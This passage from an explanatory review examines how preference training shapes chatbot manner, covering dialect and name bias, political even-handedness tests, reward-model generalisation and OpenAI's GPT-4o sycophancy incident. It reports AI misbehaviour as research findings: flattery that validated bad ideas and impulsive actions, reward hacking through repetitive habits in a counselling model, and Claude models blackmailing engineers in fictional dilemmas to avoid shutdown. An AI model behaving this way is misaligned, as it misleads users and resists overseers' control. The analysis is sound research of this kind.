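| Speakers of the dialect, race not mentioned | −1.15 | −1.03 |
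| Gap | 1.37 | 2.08 |

The gap grew because the open descriptions became kinder, while the small improvement in judgements of dialect speakers wasn't statistically significant. Hofmann and colleagues point out that common human-feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally. Raters could have given an openly racist reply a low rating, but they never saw what the model would have written if the same user had written in another dialect. However, this comparison covers only two models, which may have differed in other ways.

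The prejudice affected the models' decisions as well as the adjectives they chose. The models judged imaginary trials in which the only evidence was something the defendant had said, which is not how real courts work. They convicted 68.7% of dialect speakers and 62.1% of speakers of standard English.

Later studies still find dialect prejudice. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.1-8B and a small GPT-4-series model rate the same 2,019 pairs of tweets on 12 traits, including politeness and rudeness. The models tended to rate the dialect versions worse. The bias was stronger when both versions appeared together, although this didn't hold consistently across other Llama models. AI judges in preference training usually compare two replies together, so they may be prone to the same effect.

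Kondapally and colleagues also found more bias when the prompt named the dialect. They present this as contrary to the earlier work, but the two results are compatible because Hofmann's team named a group of people, while Kondapally's named a way of speaking. Developers may have taught models to describe African Americans kindly without changing how they judge African American English. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) found that all the models they tested were biased against dialect speakers. The bias was again greater when the prompt labelled someone as a dialect speaker than when it quoted them in dialect.

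The causes probably start before human feedback. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) puts African American English at 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets. Models trained on so little of it may also misread it. In the 2026 audit of six open-weight models, changing a tweet's dialect changed whether the model classified it as positive, negative or neutral in 13% to 48% of cases, even after the researchers excluded tweets for which translation seemed to be the cause. A chatbot that mistakes a joke for a complaint will answer in the wrong tone, even if it is polite.

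None of these later studies had people rate chatbots' replies for condescension, so the most direct evidence on respect still comes from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and may not apply to current chatbots.

### Changing only the name

Changing a user's name leaves their message untouched, so it avoids the problems of translation. OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) took the opening messages of real ChatGPT conversations and generated new replies as if the users had different names. GPT-4o then compared the replies. The study found no significant difference in quality by gender or race in GPT-4o mini, the model studied most closely.

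They also looked for pairs of replies that reinforced a harmful stereotype, such as advising John to become a doctor and Mary to become a nurse. They subtracted cases in the opposite direction, for the reason the payslip example showed. Harmful gender stereotypes appeared in fewer than 0.1% of pairs on random messages. The rate was higher when the model had more freedom, and exceeded 2% when GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote stories.

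Some of the differences were in how the replies were worded. The reply to a female name used simpler language 52.1% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. People's judgements of simplicity matched GPT-4o's only moderately (a correlation of 0.48), so most users would probably never notice. But even a slight tendency to explain things more simply to women could reinforce a stereotype across hundreds of millions of users.

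Unlike in Hofmann's study, reinforcement learning seemed to help a great deal. On a selection of tasks prone to bias, the final versions of four models showed about a fifth as much gender stereotyping as the versions before reinforcement learning. The results could differ because Eloundou's team measured replies instead of adjectives, and because OpenAI may have trained these models specifically to ignore names. Eloundou and colleagues also acknowledge that changing names can't detect bias that depends on how people write or what they write about, so a chatbot could pass this test and still patronise the user with the short paycheck.

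Stereotypes were also about twice as common when the model learned the user's name from ChatGPT's memory feature as when it learned it from a user profile. The profile came with an instruction that it was irrelevant to 99% of requests, which may explain part of the difference. If so, the lower rates with the profile partly reflect good prompting and not just training.

### When a bias score misleads

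OpenAI's earlier results were less encouraging. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT produced less toxic text than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, but not without that instruction. It was also no less biased than GPT-3 on pairs of sentences designed to reveal stereotypes, and the instruction to be respectful raised its measured bias.

That last result is less serious than it sounds, because the measure doesn't distinguish between favouring a stereotype and favouring its opposite. A model counts as unbiased if it gives both sentences in a pair the same probability, for an entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of 1 bit. An 80–20 split in either direction has an entropy of 0.72 bits, and so counts as more biased. Ouyang and colleagues thought the instruction had made the model more certain in general, and found no clear pattern in the sentences it favoured.

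Caution can distort a score in the other direction. DeepMind planned to test its dialogue models on BBQ, a set of questions in which a stereotype may lead a model to guess. When prompted to act as a dialogue assistant, the model declined to answer every question. Glaese and colleagues therefore mainly reported results from runs in which they first showed it five worked examples, and generally got similar results with as few as two. Never answering keeps a model from reinforcing stereotypes, but doesn't mean it treats people well. BBQ also wouldn't reveal omissions, such as the missing women scientists they warned about with Sparrow.

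### Opposing political views

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test of fairness between viewpoints that uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, mostly from American politics. Each pair contains similar requests from opposing sides, such as requests for persuasive essays on Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two replies were equally helpful, detailed and well supported.

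| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

The ranking is only a rough guide because Anthropic gave the Claude models a system prompt (standing instructions that the model reads before each conversation) telling them to be even-handed, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without one. Using a Claude model as the judge seems to have mattered less, since GPT-5 agreed with its verdicts on even-handedness 92% of the time. The largest disagreement was over Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. A matched test most needs to catch this fault, because a polite evasion can look fair unless it is compared with the reply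 given to the other side.

Anthropic also measured how often replies acknowledged opposing views. Claude Opus 4.1 did so most often, in 46% of replies. This figure alone doesn't measure fairness, because a model could reach it by acknowledging opposing views in 46% of its replies for each side, or in 92% of its replies for one side and none for the other.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) instead uses about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranges from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 scored each reply separately for five faults. The closest to disrespect is "user invalidation", which means dismissing the user's viewpoint beyond any factual disagreement, for instance by putting their words in scare quotes. The others are amplifying the user's slant, giving political opinions as the model's own,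 covering one side selectively, and refusing without good reason.

OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors, and that invalidation and refusals were rare. Charged liberal questions drew more bias than charged conservative ones. But the questions on a topic aren't closely matched, so the models might not be treating the two sides differently. On motherhood, for example, the neutral question is whether young mothers are happy, while a charged one is why young women have been "brainwashed" against having children.

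OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies in ordinary use show signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political replies could be much higher. If one reply in 100 were political, that rate could be as high as 1%.

### Who decides what is neutral?

OpenAI wrote ideal answers to illustrate its Model Spec's definition of objectivity, used them to develop the scoring rubric, and had its own model apply it. A low score therefore shows that ChatGPT is close to OpenAI's idea of neutrality. Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*, argued that the paper's contents didn't match its language about objectivity. Most of the five faults do concern how a chatbot behaves towards the user more than whether its claims are accurate. That makes the test more useful for studying manners,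 but it can't establish that a model meets OpenAI's stated aim of having no political bias "in any direction".

Developers also have reasons to care where others think the political centre lies. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic published its results while the Trump administration was stepping up a campaign against "woke AI". A company under political pressure shouldn't be the only judge of its own neutrality, even if its results are right. Anthropic released its prompts and grading instructions so that others could repeat the test, and it concedes that there is no agreed definition of political bias.

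Users could set the standard instead. Harrison (2025), writing for Stanford's business school, describes a study in which Republicans and Democrats both perceived a left-leaning slant in models' answers on contentious topics. Many of the models could take a more neutral stance when prompted, and more users trusted the result. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* says the company has held feedback sessions with users and civil society groups from across the political spectrum. In Coyne's terms, users' judgements are evidence about community standards. They are good evidence of whether people feel a chatbot respects their views, but people may also perceive a slant in a true statement they dislike.

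Paired prompts avoid part of this problem, because researchers can check whether two sides got equally good help without deciding where the centre is. They still have to decide which views deserve a pair. Most people would accept equally strong essays for and against rent control, but far fewer would want them for and against the safety of a well-tested vaccine. A model that wrote both vaccine essays would score well for even-handedness while misleading people who read the one against the vaccine.

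## Held-out tests: whether learned manner carries over to unseen conversations

Raters see almost none of the conversations a chatbot has with the public. To find out whether learned behaviour carries over to unseen conversations, researchers keep some conversations out of training and test the model on them. The result depends a good deal on how those conversations differ from the ones used in training.

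Suppose a developer trains a model on questions about software, and the raters consistently prefer courteous answers to condescending ones. A user might then ask a new question about software, such as why a slide show has frozen, or about an unfamiliar topic, such as why a pension statement shows two different totals. New raters might find the model's tone condescending where the original raters found it encouraging. The conversation might also continue past the turns that the raters judged, and a model that answered plainly at first might start to patronise a user who has made the same mistake four times.

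A model could pass any one of these tests and fail the others. Developers often test a reward model on a random share of the labelled pairs. This mostly tests the model on new prompts, because the same raters and topics appear in both the training and test data.

### Early tests with new raters and new topics

In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI tested InstructGPT with a second group of raters, hired from the same suppliers as the first. The new raters had provided no training labels and had not taken the screening test, but they preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's about as often as the original raters did. The prompts were also new and came from customers whose prompts OpenAI had not used in training.

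The researchers also split the original raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 69.6% of the choices made by raters in the held-out group, compared with 72.4% for raters whose labels they had trained on. This drop was small, and the raters agreed with one another at about the same rate, so there was little room to do better.

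Neither test measures manner on its own. Raters chose the better answer overall, and GPT-3 often failed to do what the user asked, so InstructGPT could win without being more polite. The new raters also did the same kind of work for the same suppliers as the original raters, so they represent the public poorly.

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Robert Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), a different team from the one behind PRISM, compared RLHF with imitation training on new topics. The tasks were summarising and following instructions. In one test, models trained to summarise Reddit posts had to summarise news articles. Models trained with RLHF carried their performance over better than those trained by imitation, especially when the test differed most from the training data. But the main measure was again task quality.

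The same study found that RLHF made a model's answers to any one prompt much less varied and, on some measures, made its answers to different prompts more alike. The second finding is more relevant to manner, because a model that writes in much the same way about everything has carried a manner over from one prompt to another. But a measure of variety can't identify that manner, because a model that was gracious to everyone could get the same score as one that patronised everyone.

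*Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that an RLHF stage made replies less verbose and also raised scores on reasoning tests. This brevity may well have carried over from chat to other tasks, but the reasoning tests scored only the model's answers, not how it addressed people.

### A default that spreads to every topic

In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models to favour certain cultural values and tested them separately on new prompts and new topics. These values are mostly a matter of content, but the experiment is still relevant to manner because it shows how far a one-sided preference can spread.

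The researchers used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions. Each question has two reasonable answers that express opposite values, such as planning a trip in detail or leaving the itinerary open. The questions cover six of these contrasts and seven areas of life. The researchers kept all questions about work and family out of training, along with a third of the questions about everything else. They then trained twelve copies of a model, two for each contrast, with one copy favouring each side.

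They then ran three tests on the questions they had kept back. They checked which answer a copy chose by default, when the prompt didn't specify a side, and whether it could take either side when told to, which they call steerability. Finally, they described one side and checked whether the copy could pick out the matching answer. The table gives the average results for Llama-3.1 after imitation training. The default starts at 50% by design, because each model has one copy for each side.

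| | Chooses the trained side by default | Takes either side when told to | Identifies both sides' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 88% | 76% |
| After, new questions on familiar topics | 100% | 0.5% | 10% |
| After, questions about work | 99% | 1% | 12% |
| After, questions about family | 99% | 1% | 11% |

The preference carried over almost perfectly to work and family, although the models had not been trained on either. GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma-4 showed the same general pattern.

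The middle column makes the models look less obedient than they were. A question counted only if the model followed instructions in both directions, so a model that always gave the trained answer would score zero while obeying half of its instructions. These models took the trained side whichever side they were told to take.

The loss was also much milder when models answered in their own words. An AI judge rated these answers on a seven-point scale, where 4 is neutral and 7 means that the model fully took the side it was told to take. When models were told to take the untrained side, the average fell from 6.28 to 5.12, which still favoured that side. Their default also moved strongly towards the trained side, from 4.00 to 6.09, although they had trained only on multiple-choice questions. People mostly use chatbots in free text, so this smaller loss is probably the better guide to what users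 would notice.

### Simulated raters who disagree

Dierking and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1 with RLHF, using labels from three simulated populations of raters. In one, every label favoured the trained side. For the other two, the researchers reversed the labels on a random 25% or 45% of the training questions. The table shows how often the resulting models chose the majority's side by default. (The paper's β is the inverse of the β used here, so the figures below are converted.)

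| Labels for the majority's side | Heavier penalty (β = 0.2) | Very light penalty (β = 0.001) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 52% | 92% |
| 75% | 58% | 93% |
| 55% | 47% | 70% |

Under the light penalty, a 75% majority had the same effect as unanimity on which answer won. The reversed questions had nothing in common, so a reward model could not predict which they were, and its best prediction was always the majority's answer. On unseen questions, the reward models for this population favoured the majority's side about 96% of the time on average.

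With a 55% majority, the reward models favoured the majority's side on about two-thirds of unseen questions, usually by a tiny margin. That was enough because the penalty, β = 0.001, was far lighter than the usual 0.01 to 0.1. At 0.001, a margin of 0.01 multiplies the odds of the favoured side by about 22,000. Within the usual range, unanimous labels produced the trained default 57% of the time at β = 0.1 and 91% at β = 0.01.

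The RLHF results on steerability are harder to interpret. In multiple choice, models with lighter penalties lost steerability faster. In free text, however, models with heavier penalties were less able to take a requested side by the end, averaging 4.3 at β = 0.1 compared with 5.4 at β = 0.001. The judge also rejected about three in ten free-text answers as malformed at both settings, so something other than a one-sided preference had also damaged these models.

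DPO gave a clearer result. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 mini with four values of β, the penalty for moving away from the original model, and its default switched almost completely to the trained side each time. The model could still take either side on more than 80% of questions with the heaviest penalty (β = 2), but on fewer than 25% with the lightest (β = 0.05). Developers can apparently change a default without losing much adaptability if they don't push the model much further than the change requires.

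### Why the default spreads and adaptability shrinks

The same cause probably explains why a model applies its training to topics it never trained on and why it ignores a plain instruction in the prompt. In training, the favoured side was always right, whatever the topic, and no prompt told the model to take the other side. "Choose the individualist answer" therefore fitted the training data exactly as well as "choose the individualist answer unless the user wants the other one". A model that learns the simpler rule will apply it to questions about family and work, and also when users have asked for something else.

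Preference data on manner could easily have the same gap. If raters reward a cheerful tone in thousands of conversations, and hardly any of those conversations include a user who has asked for a dry one, the labels give the model little evidence that it should change its tone on request. The model would then be cheerful when discussing pensions, which might be welcome, but also when a user has just asked it to stop.

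The loss seems fairly easy to repair. Dierking and colleagues gave the Llama models extra training on identifying which answer matched which side, with no instructions to take a side. Steerability rose from 0.9% to 95%, and the models still chose the trained side by default 90% of the time. The ability had probably become hard to trigger rather than disappeared. The researchers acknowledge that the identification questions were worded much like the instructions, which may account for some of the recovery.

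They suggest that models stop following an instruction largely because they can no longer tell which answer it calls for. But in a second experiment, reported in their appendix, they trained models on the majority opinions of very liberal Democrats or very conservative Republicans in Pew surveys. Steerability fell from 46% to 31%, while the models' score for identifying each group's answers rose from 13% to 33%. At least in that case, the models must have lost steerability for another reason.

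Training can also fail in the opposite direction, by improving behaviour only in the situations it covers. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a small model to show this in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They first taught it to answer as one of two characters. Alice answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, while Bob did the reverse. They then rewarded correct answers to questions labelled A. Accuracy on those rose from 40% to 63%, but accuracy on identical questions labelled B fell from 40% to zero, because the reward had selected Alice, who refused them.

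Nobody would build a chatbot this way, and the researchers present it as an artificial demonstration. But it shows why good results on the training topics don't establish how a model will behave elsewhere. If a model has learned to play a professional who is courteous to clients and curt with everyone else, labels from polite conversations with clients would reinforce both the courtesy and the curtness.

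### What reward models learn about new raters

In RLHF, what carries over to the language model depends on what the reward model has learned from its labels. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, tested this on raters left out of training. They trained small reward models on 25 overlapping selections of raters from PRISM, and did the same with English conversations from Community Alignment. Each rater was in 20 selections and absent from five. Because the raters mostly wrote their own prompts, a new rater usually meant new prompts too.

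For each pair of replies, the researchers compared the average probability that reward models trained on the pair gave to the human choice with the average from reward models not trained on it. If the averages are 95% and 55%, the 40-point difference measures how far the reward models memorised that choice instead of predicting it from a general pattern. The researchers then tested which of 84 features of the replies, and which details about the raters and models, predicted the results.

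The reward models chose correctly for 63% of unseen pairs in PRISM and 69% in Community Alignment. The researchers deliberately trained them for longer than was ideal, which lowered accuracy by two or three percentage points. On these pairs, the models relied on simple cues, favouring longer, more complex replies and replies that complied with the request. When a rater had preferred a refusal or a very short answer, the models tended to choose correctly only if they had trained on that exact pair.

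A reward model that relies on length when it scores an unfamiliar conversation could undervalue plain replies. It could score the condescending spreadsheet reply above the courteous one because the condescending reply is much longer, even if its training data included ratings from people who liked brevity.

In PRISM, the most influential factor was which of the 21 models had written a reply. The reward models had no access to the names, so they must have relied on each model's usual writing style. They did badly on unseen pairs in which a rater had rejected a generally popular model's reply. Some of what looks like a learned preference for manner may therefore be a preference for certain models' prose, which would be little help in judging a new model that was equally respectful but wrote differently.

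Politeness had little influence on predictions for unseen pairs. On the study's measure of each feature group's influence, politeness scored 0.05 in PRISM, compared with 0.36 for length and complexity and 0.44 for the model's identity. In Community Alignment, politeness scored 0.07 and length and complexity scored 0.20. As in HH-RLHF, the low scores may only mean that the replies in most pairs were about equally polite.

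The reward models were unusually bad at predicting raters' choices in unseen pairs when the rater preferred a reply that accepted the user's framing without question over one that did not. This should slightly ease the worry about flattery, because the models had not learned from such choices a general rule that uncritical replies are better.

In Community Alignment, the reward models were also much less accurate for unseen raters who had at most finished secondary school. Verhoeven and colleagues treat this as a quirk of the dataset, because nearly all these raters joined in a second round of recruitment, and their English and choice of topics didn't stand out. But education and recruitment round overlap almost completely, so the data can't show which one matters. These raters may have wanted different replies. If so, a developer that recruited only graduates would have a reward model that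 worked less well for other people, and testing it on more graduates wouldn't reveal the problem.

The reward models in this study had only one billion parameters. A smaller set of runs with three-billion-parameter models gave similar results, but developers use much larger reward models, which may rely less on crude cues. The analysis also shows which features accompany the errors, but not what causes them.

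### Habits that no single rating can catch

A reward model's small biases can grow during reinforcement learning. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) followed this process in clinical counselling and creative writing. The counselling model, a version of Qwen3.5, wrote the next reply in a conversation with a patient. Its reward model was trained on preferences derived from psychologists' annotations.

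The researchers tested the counselling model on 1,000 conversations outside its training data. Almost none of its replies began with "Okay" at the start of training, but about 60% did after 200 steps. Replies also fell into patterns, such as asking several questions at once or ending with a question that offered the patient two options. In creative writing, almost every story written for unseen prompts came to contain the word "galactic". These unwanted habits carried over to new prompts on familiar topics. A rewarded style has spread in much the same way in OpenAI's products.

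The habits even appeared in text that the reward model didn't score. The creative writing model reasons privately before it answers, and the share of this reasoning that named the Reddit forum that supplied the prompts rose from 1% to 59%.

This study measured manner fairly directly, unlike most of those above. MindEval, a benchmark of mental health support conversations, includes a score for how natural replies sound and how well they avoid repeated phrases and formulas. That score fell from 3.29 to 2.52 between the model's best point and the end of training, while the four other scores, which cover areas such as clinical accuracy and ethics, fell by 0.12 to 0.25. The reward model's score kept rising throughout.

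The psychologists could easily have missed the repeated use of "Okay" because preference labels apply to one pair of replies at a time. "Okay" is a good way to start a reply, and someone comparing two replies can't tell that the model starts most of its other replies the same way.

Baldo and colleagues tried to catch such habits as they formed. Every five training steps, another language model read 32 recent replies and looked for patterns that the reward model seemed to favour. It could add one penalty at a time to a list, and an AI judge checked every later reply against the list. The reward became:

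training reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered.

If a reply scored 1.2 but started with "Okay" and asked several questions at once, two penalties could lower its score to 0.2. The overall MindEval score at the end of training was 3.80 with the penalties and 3.37 without them. Two other AI judges also preferred the model trained with penalties, which is reassuring because the main judge was the model that had written them.

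### Later turns and a retrained reward model

Training on longer conversations did not solve the problem, even though a patient would probably notice the fifth "Okay" in a row. The researchers had the model write up to four replies to a simulated patient. The reward model scored each reply with the earlier ones as context, and the average became the reward. MindEval scores still rose and then fell while the reward model's score kept climbing, and several of the same habits appeared, including the stacked questions.

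The reward model's input included the repetition, but the model evidently didn't penalise it enough. Perhaps its training data contained few conversations where a counsellor repeated the same formula, so the labels didn't reflect how irritating this can be. Including later turns in training doesn't guarantee good manners in them if the reward model learned its standards from ordinary conversations.

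The researchers then tried to correct the reward model itself. They built about 15,000 new pairs in which the better reply avoided the habits they had found and the worse one showed at least one of them. They added these to the original 30,000 or so examples and trained a new reward model. The language model exploited that one too, mostly through different habits.

The old and new reward models were almost equally accurate on test pairs, at 78.5% and 78.6%. Neither figure indicated what would happen in training. This kind of held-out test uses replies already collected, whereas reinforcement learning searches for new replies that score highly, including ones that nobody thought to compare.

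### Training on reasons

Teaching a model why manners matter might make them carry over better. The best evidence for this comes from a more dramatic kind of behaviour. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which earlier Claude models had sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. The models' good conduct in chat had not carried over to this new kind of task. According to *How Anthropic aligns its models*, a news summary of the research, the blackmail came from the model's initial training, and the usual human-feedback data hadn't corrected it because that data covered chat and not tool use.

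Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What* reports that Anthropic's researchers cut a model's rate of blackmail on one test from 22% to 15% by training it on good responses to similar dilemmas. The rate fell to 3% when the same responses also included ethical deliberation. Training the model to advise users about their own ethical dilemmas worked as well as training on imitations of the test, and took 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) instead of 85 million. Training directly on cases like the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

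The failure of good conduct to carry over from chat to tool use seems to conflict with the results of Dierking and colleagues, whose models applied a trained preference to every topic. The most likely explanation is that their new topics were similar to the training topics. The questions about family had the same two-answer format as the training questions and involved the same contrasts. A chat and a task that involves software tools have much less in common, so a habit may hardly carry over between them even if it spreads easily between similar situations.

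Kutasov and colleagues trained on written responses, which, unlike human preference labels, can include an explanation. They didn't directly test preference labels, but their result suggests an experiment with datasets such as Community Alignment, in which many raters gave reasons for their choices. A developer could train one model on the choices alone and another on the choices and reasons, then compare the two models' manner on new topics.

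### The missing experiment

None of these studies trained a model on people's judgements of manner, with content held constant, and then had other people judge its manner in new conversations. The early tests mostly measured task quality, and the study of default answers used labels that did not come from people. The counselling study came closest, but its labels covered the whole reply, not just its manner, and AI judges scored the results.

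A direct test would start with pairs of replies that give the same information and differ only in whether they are condescending. Raters would judge pairs on a few topics, such as software and cooking. The researchers would train one copy of a model on their labels and, as a control, another on the same pairs with the labels shuffled. The control is needed because further training can change a model's behaviour regardless of the labels, as the dispute over warmth training and factual errors showed.

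People who had supplied no labels would then judge both models' replies without knowing which model wrote them. They would start with replies to new questions about software and cooking, then judge replies to questions about pensions or medicine, and then replies from the tenth turn of a long conversation. Some of these judges should come from groups not represented among the original raters, such as speakers of other dialects. The judges should rate accuracy separately.

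If training cut the share of condescending replies from 16% to 10%, researchers would need only about 490 replies from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in any one condition.

Held-out tests would also need to include conversations in which the user asks for a different manner, such as a blunt answer with no encouragement. A model could be courteous on every new topic and still keep encouraging a user who asked it not to. It would pass every test of its default manner despite this failure.

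## Deployed systems: two documented failures of rewarded manner

A chatbot's release is in effect its largest held-out test, though it has no control group. OpenAI has published accounts of two cases in which it learned after release that it had rewarded the wrong manner. In the first, an April 2025 update to GPT-4o led ChatGPT to flatter its users. In the second, later models developed a habit of mentioning goblins.

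### A reward from the thumbs buttons

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Staff developed many small changes, tested them separately and combined them into one new model. Its reinforcement learning used a weighted mix of rewards, including ones for accuracy, safety and whether users liked the replies.

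For the April update, OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. The update also included changes meant to make better use of recent data and of memory, the information ChatGPT stores about a user. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented figures shows how changes that look harmless separately could together favour flattery. Suppose a user has a bad business idea, and the main reward scores a candid reply 0.6 higher than a flattering one. The thumbs reward favours the flattering reply by 0.5, and another change in the update favours it by 0.2. The candid reply still leads by 0.1 with only the thumbs reward added, and by 0.4 with only the other change, but the flattering reply leads by 0.1 with both. At β = 0.1, the original reward would multiply the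 odds of the candid reply by about 400, while the combined reward would multiply the odds of the flattering one by 2.7.

OpenAI hasn't explained how it turned thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks into a reward, but Lambert (2025) infers in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* that it trained a reward model to predict which one a user would click. Users who click rate a single reply, rather than comparing replies as they would for a preference label. They have usually also written the prompt, and Lambert quotes the researcher John Schulman's view that sycophancy probably results when the same person does both. This seems plausible, since a user who asks about their own business plan has more reason than a stranger to enjoy praise for it.

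### Good scores and uneasy testers

Before the launch, OpenAI ran the new model on fixed sets of prompts that covered mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve launches measured sycophancy.

OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the model to a small number of users and comparing them with people using the old version. Those given the new model seemed to like it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Four of them said that users preferred the replies of the winning version, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

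Users approved of the model in this trial, but the trial could hardly have detected the problem because it didn't test whether their approval was warranted. OpenAI judged such trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. It had just trained the model partly on clicks, so a model that had learned to win approval with flattery would be expected to do well.

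OpenAI also had experienced staff talk to each new model, in what it called "vibe checks". Some were concerned about the change in tone and style, and some said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI reports that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. But the employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and prolong conversations, and set up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy.

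Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal finding. In either case, the people whose job was to judge manner noticed something that the scores did not show. OpenAI had to choose between their judgement and the scores. It released the model because trial users had liked it, and later called that decision wrong. Lambert finds the mistake understandable because researchers are used to trusting measurements over gut feeling.

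The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users quickly complained about extravagant praise. When one jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". OpenAI also found that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday the company changed the system prompt to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

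### What OpenAI established and what it inferred

OpenAI could establish some of these facts from its own records, including which reward it added, how the tests turned out and when it withdrew the update. It was much less certain about the cause. It called its explanation an "early assessment", wrote that each change "may have played a part", and thought the thumbs data had "likely" amplified the shift. A proper test would be to retrain the model without the thumbs reward and compare the two versions. OpenAI describes no such comparison in either of its accounts.

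The flattery may have had other causes. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former US government technologists, quotes an OpenAI model designer who said that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. If so, some of the flattery came from the model's instructions rather than its training. OpenAI also found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

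The timing is also a problem for any explanation based only on the thumbs reward. *ChatGPT’s Flattery Problem* (Crouse, 2025) reported complaints about fawning replies on 22 April, before the update came out, and linked them to an update of 27 March. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI rolled back to this March version, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic. The rollback therefore removed the worst of the flattery but not all of it.

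A reward introduced in April can't explain flattery in March, but it isn't clear that clicks were new to training. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first and shorter account, describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as one of the ways the company generally teaches its models. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) took the longer account to mean that OpenAI had never used the clicks in this way before, and was surprised. Clicks may have influenced the March version by some other route, or that version may have become sycophantic for a different reason.

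### Testing after the rollback

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to consider blocking a release over personality problems, even when trial results were good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its offline tests and trials, and let some volunteers try models early.

OpenAI later also trained its models to be less sycophantic. According to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company scored replies to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. On a fixed set of messages, the main GPT-5 chat model scored 0.052 for sycophancy, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early trials with real users, sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones.

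These are large improvements, and the trials with real users make it less likely that the model had merely learned to pass a fixed test. However, OpenAI doesn't say whether the same grader produced the scores for both training and testing. If it did, the model could have learned to avoid only the flattery that this grader detected. Georgetown Law reports a similar warning from AI experts that sycophancy could become more skilful and harder to detect. In Fortune (2025), researchers also doubted there was an easy fix.

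### Where the goblins came from

After the rollback, OpenAI also promised to let users choose from several personalities, since one default could not suit everybody. One of these, "Nerdy", led to the second failure. Its system prompt described a playful, enthusiastic mentor and included the instruction to "undercut pretension through playful use of language".

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) dates the first clear signs to November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so staff checked its replies for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few replies asked them to include those words. They found that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and the use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI wasn't especially alarmed. It doesn't give the original rates, so both words could still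 have been rare after the increase.

Mentions of the creatures became more common with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found a pattern. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", so the word appeared about 78 times as often per reply with this personality as in the rest of ChatGPT. The prompt's instruction to be playful explained some of this, but not why the habit kept growing from one model to the next.

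OpenAI then compared replies written during reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with other replies to the same task. The reward for the Nerdy personality tended to score the replies with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited. OpenAI doesn't report how much higher the scores were.

The comparison also does not prove that the word itself earned the reward, since replies that mentioned goblins may have had more jokes or livelier metaphors. Replacing "goblin" with "problem" in the same replies and scoring them again would help separate these explanations. Under either explanation, training could make mentions of goblins more common.

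### How a tic leaves its setting

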